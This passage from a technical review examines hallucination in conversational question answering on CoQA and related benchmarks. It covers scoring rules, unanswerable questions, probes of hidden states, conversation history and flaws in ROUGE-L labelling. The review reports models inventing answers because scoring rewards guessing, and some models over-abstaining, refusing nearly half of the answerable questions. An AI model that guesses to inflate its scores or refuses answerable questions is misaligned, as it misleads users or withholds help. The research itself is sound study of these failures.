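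The guesses start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the training text contains none, provided that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain, but the scoring gives developers little reason to teach this. Supplying a text doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a system that searches for documents still gains by guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

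As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose to penalize mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction sets a confidence threshold t, a probability of being right below which the model should abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

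With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). Suppose a model has to name the day of Annie's visit, and its best guess, Saturday, has a 60 percent chance of being right. Answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90 percent, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so it should answer. Ordinary scoring rewards guessing in both cases.

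Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions that come without a passage. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, which would have looked like a step backwards on an ordinary leaderboard. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, the same change raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating a penalty of 3 or 9 points in the question did not make the models cautious enough. Without the double check, all four scored below zero and would have done better to abstain every time.

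This shows what the scoring rewards, but not that any particular model guesses because of it. Testing that requires changing the reward and seeing whether the behavior changes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment with mathematics problems. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

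### The weight of unanswerable questions in CoQA

The argument needs adjusting for CoQA, where "unknown" is the reference answer to some questions and earns full marks. Let q be the probability that the passage lacks the answer, and p the probability that the model's best guess matches the reference. Abstaining is the better choice only if q is greater than p. In SQuAD 2.0, where a third of the questions are unanswerable, a model with no other information about a question can set q at 0.33. In CoQA the equivalent figure is 0.013, and almost any plausible guess is more likely than that to match the reference.

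CoQA's overall score is an average over questions, so a system that never replies "unknown" loses at most 1.3 points out of 100. A more cautious system can lose more. Suppose one system always answers and scores 85 on the answerable questions, which gives it 83.9 overall. A second, otherwise identical system recognizes every unanswerable question but also abstains on 2 percent of the answerable ones, and it scores 83.5. The overall score therefore ranks the system that invents an answer whenever the passage has none above the one that abstains. On SQuAD 2.0, a system that always answers can lose 33 points.

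CoQA has so few unanswerable questions because the annotators asking them could see the passage and seldom asked about something it left out. In QuAC, another conversational dataset, only the answerer saw the text, and about 20 percent of the questions are unanswerable, as *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) points out. According to *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, SQuAD 2.0 has the most varied unanswerable questions and tends towards ones that a confused person might ask, while those in QuAC are mostly about information that the article could have contained but doesn't.

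On the unanswerable questions in CoQA's development set, Reddy and colleagues report an F1 score of 72.3 for humans and 55.0 for the best of their models. The human score for the whole test set is 88.8, so people agree much less about these questions than about the rest. "Unknown" shares no words with an answer such as "12", so there is hardly any partial credit, and a score of 72.3 means roughly that people disagreed in more than a quarter of cases about whether the passage contained an answer. Some of the models' failures on these questions must therefore be inferences that a sensible reader would also make. The development set has 500 passages with about 15 questions each. If 1.3 percent of those questions are unanswerable, there are only about 100, and chance alone could move a score by four or five points.

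Annotators may have made the opposite mistake more often. *Multi-Type Conversational Question-Answer Generation with Closed-ended and Unanswerable Questions* (2022) reports that human raters considered 4.3 percent of a sample of CoQA questions unanswerable, over three times the official share. If they were right, about 3 in every 100 CoQA questions have a reference answer that the passage does not support, like the "Yes" about the American Anthropological Association. A model that abstained on exactly the questions they considered unanswerable would gain at most 1.3 points and could lose up to 3. The raters may have been stricter than the original annotators about what counts as an answer, but the scoring would still penalize a model that was equally strict.

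### Telling the model that there may be no answer

Because CoQA has so few unanswerable questions, most of the research uses other datasets. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three instruction-trained models on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. For Natural Questions, they created unanswerable cases by pairing a question with the most similar paragraph from the same article that did not contain the answer. For MuSiQue, they used questions with part of the evidence missing and put a similar paragraph in its place.

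Both prompts asked the model to answer from the passage, and one also told it what to reply if the passage contained no answer. The researchers recorded whether the model attempted an answer, correct or not. The F1 score in the table therefore measures how well the model abstained, rather than word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

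| Model | Prompt | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | plain | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| | with hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | plain | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| | with hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| OPT-IML (30 billion) | plain | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| | with hint | 85.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 |

The hint raised one score by almost 80 points, but it lowered token F1 on the answerable questions by 8.3 percent on average. These models are old, but the result still matters for interpreting CoQA experiments. A prompt that does not mention abstention, like the one about Cotton the kitten, corresponds to the plain rows of the table. An invented answer to such a prompt may show only that the model treated the task as answering every question.

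Worked examples in the prompt can strengthen that impression. When two answered questions were added to the plain prompt, OPT-IML's score on SQuAD fell from 43.9 to 10.0, but the two Flan models' scores rose.

### Reading answerability from the hidden state

The hint contains no information about the passage, so a model that abstains on the right questions once it has the hint must have some way to tell which ones the passage doesn't answer. Slobodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this ability in models given only the plain prompt, and found some in the less probable replies. When they had Flan-UL2 produce three candidate replies and counted an abstention in any of them as abstaining, its F1 on SQuAD rose from 50.1 to 65.4.

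They then took the hidden state, the network's list of numbers for a token, from the last layer for the first token of the reply. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "unanswerable" if the sum passes a threshold. Trained on 800 examples, it reached an F1 of 89.9 for Flan-T5 on SQuAD, compared with 37.3 for the model's own replies to the same prompt. Across all models and datasets, its scores for the plain prompt ranged from 75.5 to 90.4. The same kind of classifier never scored above 48.4 using the first layer, before the network has combined the words of the question with those of the passage.

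A classifier can find information in a network's hidden state that the network itself never uses. To test whether Flan-UL2 used the information about whether a question was answerable, the researchers erased it. They computed a projection that changes the hidden state as little as possible but leaves no linear classifier able to recover answerability from it, and applied it while the model produced the first token of each reply to SQuAD questions. The model's F1 for recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that it had been using the information.

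On answerable questions, the share of exactly correct answers fell only from 87.1 to 82.0 percent, so the model could still answer most of them after the projection. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it does not show what the remaining 31.2 depends on. It could be information in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or later tokens that the projection did not change.

### Adding the signal instead of erasing it

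Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same three datasets and a fourth, RepLiQA. One SQuAD question asks what type of architecture came after Early Gothic, but the passage mentions only the Norman style that came before it. At many places in the network, they averaged the activations for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones, which gave a direction in which the activations could be shifted. They added each direction in turn to the model's activations while it processed new questions, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

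Adding this direction at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2 percent of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19.4 percent on unanswerable questions and 2.0 percent on answerable ones.

The intervention shows more than a correlation. Unanswerable questions may differ from answerable ones in other ways, such as how closely they resemble the passage, and a classifier could rely on that difference even if it had no influence on the reply. The intervention changes only the activations and keeps the passage and question the same, so the change in behavior must come from the activations. What the direction represents is less clear. It makes the models abstain even when the answer is in the passage, so it could represent abstaining rather than missing evidence. The researchers had also selected it because it made the models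 abstain.

Measuring the activations without changing them gives better evidence that the direction tracks answerability. Their position along the direction identified 83.6 percent of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9 percent for Gemma. On datasets other than the one used to find the direction, this rate fell by 7.4 percent on average, compared with 30.2 percent for a classifier like the one from 2023. The smaller drop suggests that the direction doesn't merely capture a quirk of one dataset. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 errors by hand and found that 26 were mistakes in the dataset's labels.

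A model with such a signal can still answer if other parts of the network outweigh it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this in ten models on three datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Their margin is the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer minus the highest logit of any token that could begin an abstention. If these logits are 12.0 and 9.5, the margin is 2.5 and the model should answer. The sign of the margin matched the actual reply 97.6 percent of the time.

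Each attention head and feed-forward layer raises or lowers the margin between answering and abstaining. The researchers found that typically only about 5 percent of these components have most of the influence on the decision. Those that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push toward abstaining in later ones, where their effect is often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised the rate of abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent.

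The idea that early components favor answering and late ones favor abstaining is probably too simple. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that supposedly favor answering, 31.7 percent of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 percent switched the other way. These components evidently also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. A small separate network that used the components' individual contributions, rather than their sum, made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It also reduced abstentions on answerable questions to 12.7 percent. The model therefore seems to lose some information about answerability when it adds the contributions together.

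### Abstaining when the answer is there

A test of abstention has to include questions the model should answer, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never give an unsupported answer but would be useless. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built PFaithBench, a benchmark in which each question appears twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that lacks the key information. For the question about Jessica's age, the second passage would leave out the clause saying she was turning 80.

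The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs, drawn from SQuAD, two datasets whose questions require several facts, and one that includes passages contradicting real-world knowledge. For most sources, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the evidence, and two graduate students discarded the rewrites that still supported an answer. Every model received a prompt to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Over-answering is the share of insufficient passages for which the model gives an answer, and over-abstention is the share of sufficient passages for which it gives none. The last column of the table is the share of pairs in which the model answered correctly from the first passage and abstained on the second.

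| Model | Over-answering (%) | Over-abstention (%) | Right on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 32.6 | 7.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 84.7 | 1.0 | 10.7 |

Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had the lowest rate of over-answering among the 39 models in the study, but it also had the highest rate of over-abstention, refusing almost half the questions it could have answered from the passage. A low over-answering rate is therefore not enough to show that a model is faithful to the passage. Qwen3-1.7B hardly ever refused a question it could have answered, but it hardly ever refused unanswerable questions either.

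Even together, the two rates can mislead if they come from different questions. A model that abstains whenever a question sounds obscure, whatever the passage contains, could get respectable rates on both sets. On PFaithBench, it would treat the two versions of each question alike and so fail every pair.

In 35 of the 39 models, over-answering was clearly the more common error, even though all of them were instructed to abstain. The hint that made a large difference in 2023 therefore does not solve the problem. Some of these answers come from memory, since every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage lacked it, and in most model families the larger models did so more often. But memory can't explain all of them, because the models in MemoReason did not consistently abstain more when the subject was invented.

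### Models that reason before answering

PFaithBench includes twelve Qwen models tested with their thinking mode both on and off. In ten of the twelve, thinking increased over-answering, often by more than 20 percentage points, and reduced the share of pairs that the model got right. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B answered 56.6 percent of the questions with insufficient passages, up from 27.9 percent. Its over-abstention fell from 6.4 to 2.1 percent, far too little to offset the increase. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison is between long reasoning that the model was trained to do and a shorter explanation given on request.

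Reasoning usually didn't help. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose over-answering fell from 32.1 to 17.3 percent with thinking on. It also got more pairs right in that mode than any other model in the study. Nguyen and colleagues also cite large evaluations in which neither greater model size nor longer reasoning reliably improved abstention. PFaithBench covers only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

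Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is how developers train reasoning models. The training rewards answers that a program can verify as correct and often counts an abstention as a mistake, the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. The comparison of the two modes fits this explanation but does not test it.

### Training on both kinds of passage

The researchers tested how the mix of training questions affects a model by training three small models on different proportions of questions with sufficient and insufficient passages. They rewarded correct answers when the passage was sufficient and abstentions when it was not. After training on sufficient passages alone, both Llama models answered every question whose passage was insufficient. After training on insufficient passages alone, no model got any pairs right. An even mix gave the best or nearly the best results.

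Nearly all CoQA questions can be answered from the passage, so fine-tuning on it probably trains a model to respond as if every passage contains an answer. The effect could be larger or smaller than in the PFaithBench experiments, which rewarded a model's own replies instead of training it to imitate reference answers.

Adding unanswerable questions from another dataset to the training data can teach a model to recognize where a question came from instead of checking the passage. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answerable questions that required several facts and unanswerable questions from SQuAD. The model then answered 63.4 percent of the questions requiring several facts when the passage lacked the evidence, and refused 61.7 percent of the SQuAD questions when the passage contained the evidence. When each question appeared in training with both kinds of passage, those rates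 were 18.1 and 7.7 percent.

Researchers could make such pairs from CoQA quite easily, because its rationales mark which part of the passage to remove. They would also have to check the conversation, since an earlier answer may already contain the removed fact.

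## Errors that come from the conversation history

A model can also give an unsupported answer because it misinterprets the question. In a sample of 150 CoQA questions, Reddy and colleagues found that 49.7 percent referred back to the conversation explicitly, with a word such as "he" or "it", and 19.8 percent did so implicitly, as in "Where?". The other 30.5 percent could be answered without the earlier turns.

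### A wrong "he" and a wrong "where"

One CoQA passage is about the 2013 race for governor of Virginia between the Democrat Terry McAuliffe and the Republican Ken Cuccinelli. The questioner asks who the Democratic candidate is, then "Who is his opponent?", and then "What party does he belong to?"

To answer the last question, a model has to link "he" to Cuccinelli, even though "his" in the question before referred to McAuliffe. It then has to find the words "Republican Ken Cuccinelli" and answer "Republican". If it links "he" to McAuliffe instead, it will find "Democrat Terry McAuliffe" and answer "Democrat". That answer is fluent, appears in the passage and is true of McAuliffe, but it contradicts the passage because the question is about Cuccinelli.

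Earlier in the same conversation, the questioner asks what the candidates are running for, gets the answer "Governor", and follows up with "Where?" The model has to restore the missing words ("Where are they running for governor?"), find the mention of the Virginia governor's race and write "Virginia". But the passage also says that Cuccinelli will probably give a concession speech in Richmond. A model that connects "Where?" to the speech instead of the race will answer "Richmond".

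Checking for such mistakes requires the conversation as well as the passage. The passage supports "McAuliffe is a Democrat", but the model claimed "Cuccinelli is a Democrat", and only the earlier turns show that its answer was about Cuccinelli. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes a system for answering from supplied passages over several turns, reports a similar problem in scoring. Its automatic faithfulness judge sometimes scored replies too highly when they were internally consistent but off topic.

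### How many earlier turns people need

Reddy and colleagues also tested how much people depend on the conversation to answer questions. They took 300 questions of one or two words, which were likely to depend on the conversation, and varied how many earlier turns people could see. F1 was 19.9 with no earlier turns, 79.8 with one, 85.3 with two and 86.4 with the whole conversation. For most of these questions, the previous question and answer were enough. Because the test used only very short questions, hiding the earlier turns would lower F1 less on CoQA as a whole.

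The 2018 models gained much less from earlier turns. On the full development set, Augmented DrQA scored 62.7 with no history, 67.2 with two turns and 64.5 with the full history. A system can evidently answer many questions without knowing exactly what they refer to. For example, if a story has only one man in it, it is clear from the passage alone who "he" is.

### Testing with human answers or the model's own

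In the standard CoQA test, the conversation that a model receives is not its own. Before the tenth question, the program supplies the first nine questions with the answers that a human annotator wrote, whatever the model itself answered. The model therefore computes

P(answer | passage, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ),

where each a is a human answer. This gives every system the same input and keeps the questions natural, because the questioner wrote each one after seeing those answers. In actual use, a model has only its own earlier answers, right or wrong.

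Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, compared a model's scores on CoQA's development set when the conversation history contained human answers and when it contained the model's own. They used SDNet, a network that picks a span or answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and gave it the two previous turns. Its F1 was 76.0 with human answers in those turns and 71.6 with its own. The score fell in all five domains, with the smallest drop on Wikipedia passages (3.3 points) and the largest on news (5.2).

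In a further experiment with children's stories, they broke down the scores by the length of the question:

| Question length (tokens) | F1, human answers in history | F1, model's own answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.4 | 38.2 | 25.2 |
| 3–4 | 59.9 | 50.3 | 9.6 |
| 5–6 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 6.1 |
| 7–9 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 or more | 60.2 | 60.4 | −0.2 |

Long questions usually name their subject, so a wrong earlier answer has little effect on them. Very short questions take nearly all their meaning from the history, so their scores fall by much more than the 4.4-point average for the whole development set.

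One conversation is about a girl and her dog in the woods. SDNet correctly answered that the girl felt scared, but it answered "How about the dog?" with "little", which makes no sense. The next question was "How did he feel?" When the history contained human answers, SDNet answered that the dog "was acting very interested". When the history contained SDNet's own answers, it answered "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl in the passage.

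Mandya and colleagues attribute this to the bad answer in the history. But the human answer to "How about the dog?" was "acting very interested", so the human history already contained the answer to the next question. Part of the gap between the two tests must come from human histories that contain later answers, rather than from errors caused by the model's own earlier answers.

The researchers call these compounding errors, meaning that each mistake makes the next more likely. If mistakes build up this way, the gap between the two kinds of history should be wider in longer conversations. It was 5.7 points in conversations of fewer than 12 rounds and 6.8 points in those of more than 12, a small difference on a small set of stories. The evidence that a wrong answer harms the next few turns is much stronger than the evidence that the harm keeps growing.

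Further training can reduce the problem. Mandya and colleagues trained SDNet further on histories in which each earlier answer was equally likely to be the human's or the model's. On the children's stories, this raised F1 from 54.1 to 59.1 when the history contained the model's own answers. The original model scored 61.6 with human answers in the history.

*CoDi* (Huber, Einolghozati et al., 2024) made the same comparison on CoQA with small language models. It scored recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, dropped from 89.0 to 78.8 when it switched to its own history. But its average answer also shrank from 89 words to 16, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to include the right word. A model the researchers had trained on synthetic conversations averaged 4.7 words with either history, and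 its recall fell only from 86.3 to 84.2. This smaller drop is probably a better estimate of the harm done by the history itself.

### Questions that no longer fit

Replacing the human answers with the model's own creates another problem, because the questioner wrote the next question in response to a different answer. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) examined this in QuAC, the conversational dataset whose questioners could not see the text. In one conversation, the questioner asks for the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb. The reference answer is "Punch in the Face", and the next question is "How did it fare?" The model had replied that it could not answer, so "it" had nothing to refer to.

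In 100 conversations with the best system tested, 23 percent of the questions became invalid. Of these, 44.0 percent referred to something no longer mentioned in the conversation, 39.1 percent did not fit the conversation, and 16.9 percent now had a different correct answer. In 37 percent of the cases with a broken reference, the model had answered an open-ended question correctly but differently from the annotator.

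The researchers therefore had people talk to the models. Workers who could not see the passage asked each model 8 to 12 questions. They then read the passage and judged the answers, and two more people checked every judgement. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions. In the table, the first two columns of scores come from QuAC's prepared questions and the last from the live conversations.

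| System | F1, human history | F1, own history | Accuracy in live conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9 |

F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the rankings can be compared. GraphFlow beats BERT when the history is human, but loses to it in both other columns. The standard test can therefore rank a system higher even though it does worse with real users.

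People also asked different questions when they talked to a machine. For three of the four systems, between 33 and 35 percent of the questions were unanswerable, compared with 20.2 percent in QuAC. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' mistakes, which interrupted the conversation and made sensible follow-up questions harder to ask. A model's mistakes can therefore lead to more unanswerable questions, to which it may invent answers.

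The extra checks were necessary because workers tended to accept any answer of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question, without looking it up in the passage. A user who has no passage is even less likely to notice a wrong date, and may base the next question on it.

### Later turns in current models

More recent research on long conversations mostly uses tasks without a passage. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) starts with 950 open questions about law, research, medicine and coding, and another language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, for a total of three turns. Except in coding, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge searches the web to check whether the source exists and supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0 percent without web search and 30.2 percent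 with it. These figures measure errors in what a model recalls or looks up, not how well it reads a supplied text.

Fan and colleagues found that the hallucination rate rose in later turns for law, research and medicine, and fell for coding. They argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research questions, between 3.7 and 20.5 percent of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. Some errors therefore persist, but they may not cause the whole rise, because the questions also change from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall in coding to follow-up questions that became narrower and easier. In the other subjects, the follow-ups may have been harder.

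A better test keeps the user's messages the same and changes only the model's earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) first had a language model label 729 GPT-5.2 replies in 150 real chats. It labeled 104 of them (14.3 percent) as harmfully influenced by earlier replies, including 27 that repeated a false fact. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. None of the 96 cases in the three most common categories of harmful influence remained. The design partly guarantees this result, since a model can hardly repeat a false fact from a reply that is no longer there. But it suggests that the content of the replies, rather than the length of the conversation, caused the problems.

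On average, a model's earlier replies do little harm to its final one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. They replaced all the earlier replies of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with the word "Acknowledged" and had each model write its final reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also selected 237 conversations in which the model had done badly and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but for 57.6 percent of the replies tested, the replacement made no difference. Evidently only some earlier replies do harm. One of the six kinds of task was summarizing supplied documents, and the others included mathematics, code and database queries.

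As a conversation goes on, a model's answers may become wrong while its replies still read well. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three older models track quantities such as budgets and stocks over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, but the replies' logical coherence fell far less. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy more than 0.5 higher.

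*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reports a test that used a document stitched together from two research articles. Every model detected the problem when it received the document and all the questions at once. When the conversation opened with a request to explain how the introduction, results and conclusion were connected, only Qwen3.5-Plus, Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.4 detected it consistently. That request wrongly implies that the parts belong together, so the user's false premise may have misled the other models as much as their own first reply did. None of these studies measures how often a current model's wrong answer about a short passage leads to another wrong answer.

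### Answers supported only by an earlier answer

Suppose a model answers that Jessica is expecting four visitors. When the user asks "Who?", the model answers "Annie, Melanie, Josh and Margaret". The second answer is consistent with the first but unsupported, because the passage doesn't mention Margaret. Earlier turns can clarify what a question means, but the model's earlier answers are not evidence about who is visiting Jessica. A checker that treated the whole conversation as evidence would accept Margaret once the model had mentioned her.

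A supported answer can also be marked wrong. Suppose a model is asked for McAuliffe's opponent and wrongly names McAuliffe. If a user who hasn't read the passage then asks "What party does he belong to?", "he" means McAuliffe, and "Democrat" is a supported answer. A test that uses the model's own answers as the conversation history would still mark it wrong, because the reference answer is "Republican". The model loses points for both answers although only the first was unsupported, so a drop in F1 overstates the number of unsupported answers.

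If the user asks why Margaret is coming, the model should reply that the passage does not mention her and withdraw its earlier answer. The standard CoQA test never requires this, because the program replaces each mistake with a human answer before it asks the next question. The test therefore can't show whether a model would repeat its mistake, build on it or correct it, or what a user would have asked next.

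Some studies that use CoQA leave out the conversation. *CHORD*, for instance, uses only the first question about each story, to avoid near-duplicates in its training and test data. A first question has no earlier turns to refer back to, so results on that data don't show whether a detector would catch an answer about the wrong person when "he" refers to someone from an earlier turn.

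## Scoring an answer against reference answers

The F1 scores in the earlier sections come from a program that compares a model's answer with the annotators' answers. The program does not use the passage, so the scores measure only agreement with the annotators. Many studies of hallucination use the same kind of comparison to decide which answers to call hallucinated.

### Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L

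Before comparing two answers, the scoring program removes differences that rarely affect meaning. Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, a copy of the code that scores SQuAD, converts both answers to lower case and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". CoQA's scoring also ignores punctuation and articles. Such differences can greatly affect whether text matches. Reddy and colleagues found only 37 percent of CoQA's answers in the passage character for character, but 66.8 percent when they ignored case and punctuation.

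The cleaning can also erase a real difference between answers. For example, deleting punctuation turns "1.5 million" into "15 million", so the program treats the two as the same answer.

Exact match is 1 if the two cleaned answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The exact match code on Hugging Face cleans the text the same way. If the reference is "80", the answer "80" scores 1 and "turning 80" scores 0.

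Token F1 gives partial credit. The tokens here are whole words, not the word pieces that a language model uses. Let |a| be the number of words in the answer, |r| the number in the reference, and m the number they share. Precision is m/|a|, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference. Recall is m/|r|, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (|a| + |r|).

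ROUGE-L, a measure first used for summaries, also takes account of word order. It replaces m with ℓ, the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L = 2ℓ / (|a| + |r|).

Since ℓ is never larger than m, ROUGE-L is never higher than token F1 when both measures split the text into words the same way.

Reddy and colleagues made F1 their main measure because CoQA's answers are free-form and exact match would be too harsh. They argued that word overlap remains reliable for such answers because, when annotators edited a span for fluency, more than two thirds of the edits inserted or deleted a single word. This argument is reasonable for systems that learned to answer in the annotators' style, but people still lose points for their choice of words. In the researchers' breakdown of answers that are not in the passage, humans scored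 97.7 when the answer was "yes" but only 77.2 when it was a span edited for fluency.

### Combining four reference answers

SQuAD's program compares an answer with each reference separately and keeps the highest score. CoQA modifies this rule so that human and model scores are comparable. A human score comes from comparing one of the four human answers with the other three, so a model compared with all four would have an extra chance to match. CoQA therefore scores the model against four sets of three references, each leaving out a different answer, and averages the best scores from the four sets.

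The best-matching reference is in three of these sets, and in the fourth the second-best takes its place. If f₁ is the highest of the four F1 scores and f₂ the second highest, the rule therefore comes to

score = ¾ f₁ + ¼ f₂.

Reddy and colleagues mention the question "did Jenny like her new room?", which people answered with both "she loved it" and "yes". Suppose three of the four references are "yes" and one is "she loved it". A model that answers "she loved it" gets 1 under SQuAD's rule but 0.75 under CoQA's, because the second-best reference shares no words with it. Likewise, if one annotator misread the passage and the other three did not, a model that gives the same wrong answer still gets at least 0.75.

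Some studies have fewer than four reference answers. The original version of CoQA on Hugging Face lacked the three extra answers, which a later copy on the site adds. If the only reference is "she loved it", the answer "yes" scores 0, while "she hated it" scores 0.67 because two of its three words are in the reference.

### An invented visitor

In the conversation about Jessica's birthday, the questioner asks how many visitors she expects and then "Who?" The reference answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh", which has four words. Consider two answers:

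- "Annie, Melanie, Josh and Sarah" invents a visitor.
- "Jessica's granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie, and Melanie's husband Josh" is fully supported.

The first answer has five words and contains all four words of the reference. Its precision is 4/5 and its recall is 4/4, so its token F1 is 8/9. ROUGE-L uses the longest shared sequence, which has only three words because "and" and "Josh" are in the wrong order. The second answer has ten words, since deleting the apostrophes leaves "jessicas" and "melanies" as single words. It contains the whole reference in the right order.

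| Answer | Words | m | ℓ | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Sarah | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| With family relations | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 8/14 = 0.57 |

The answer with the invented visitor scores better on both measures because the supported answer has more extra words. Both formulas treat an extra word the same whether the passage supports it or the model made it up, so "Sarah" lowers the score as much as "granddaughter" does.

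Researchers turn such scores into labels by choosing a threshold. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, label a CoQA answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L is below 0.3. As an alternative, they use exact match, which labels both answers about the visitors as hallucinations. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list several other detector studies that use thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 or both. The choice can affect which detector appears to work best.

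Both answers pass at 0.3, so the invented visitor counts as correct. Both also pass at 0.5, but the supported answer barely does. Some programs split "Jessica's" into "jessica" and "s", which gives the supported answer twelve words and a ROUGE-L of exactly 0.5. A rule that requires more than 0.5 then rejects it and accepts the wrong answer, Sarah. No threshold can accept the supported answer and reject the wrong one, because the wrong one scores higher.

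When the reference is short, an answer's length alone can decide its label. If the reference is one word and the answer contains it among n words, ROUGE-L is 2/(n + 1). The answer scores above 0.3 only if it has at most five words, and above 0.5 only if it has at most two. With the reference "80", the six-word answer "Jessica is turning 80 years old" scores 0.29, so the 0.3 rule labels it a hallucination. But if the annotator wrote "she was turning 80", the wrong answer "she was turning 79" scores 0.75 and passes. CoQA's answers average 2.7 words, so a model that answers in full sentences can get many hallucination labels without making any unsupported claims.

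### Yes-or-no answers

"Yes" makes up 11.1 percent of CoQA's answers and "no" 8.7 percent. A program that answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question would therefore match the reference on about 56 percent of them without using the passage.

The plain generator from 2018 scored 69.6 on "yes" answers, 60.2 on "no" answers, and 20.2 on answers that appear in the passage. If it had been guessing blindly between "yes" and "no", those two scores would add up to about 100, because saying "yes" more often raises one as much as it lowers the other. They add up to 129.8, so the generator had some useful information. That information could have come from the wording of the questions rather than the passage, since people don't ask about things at random.

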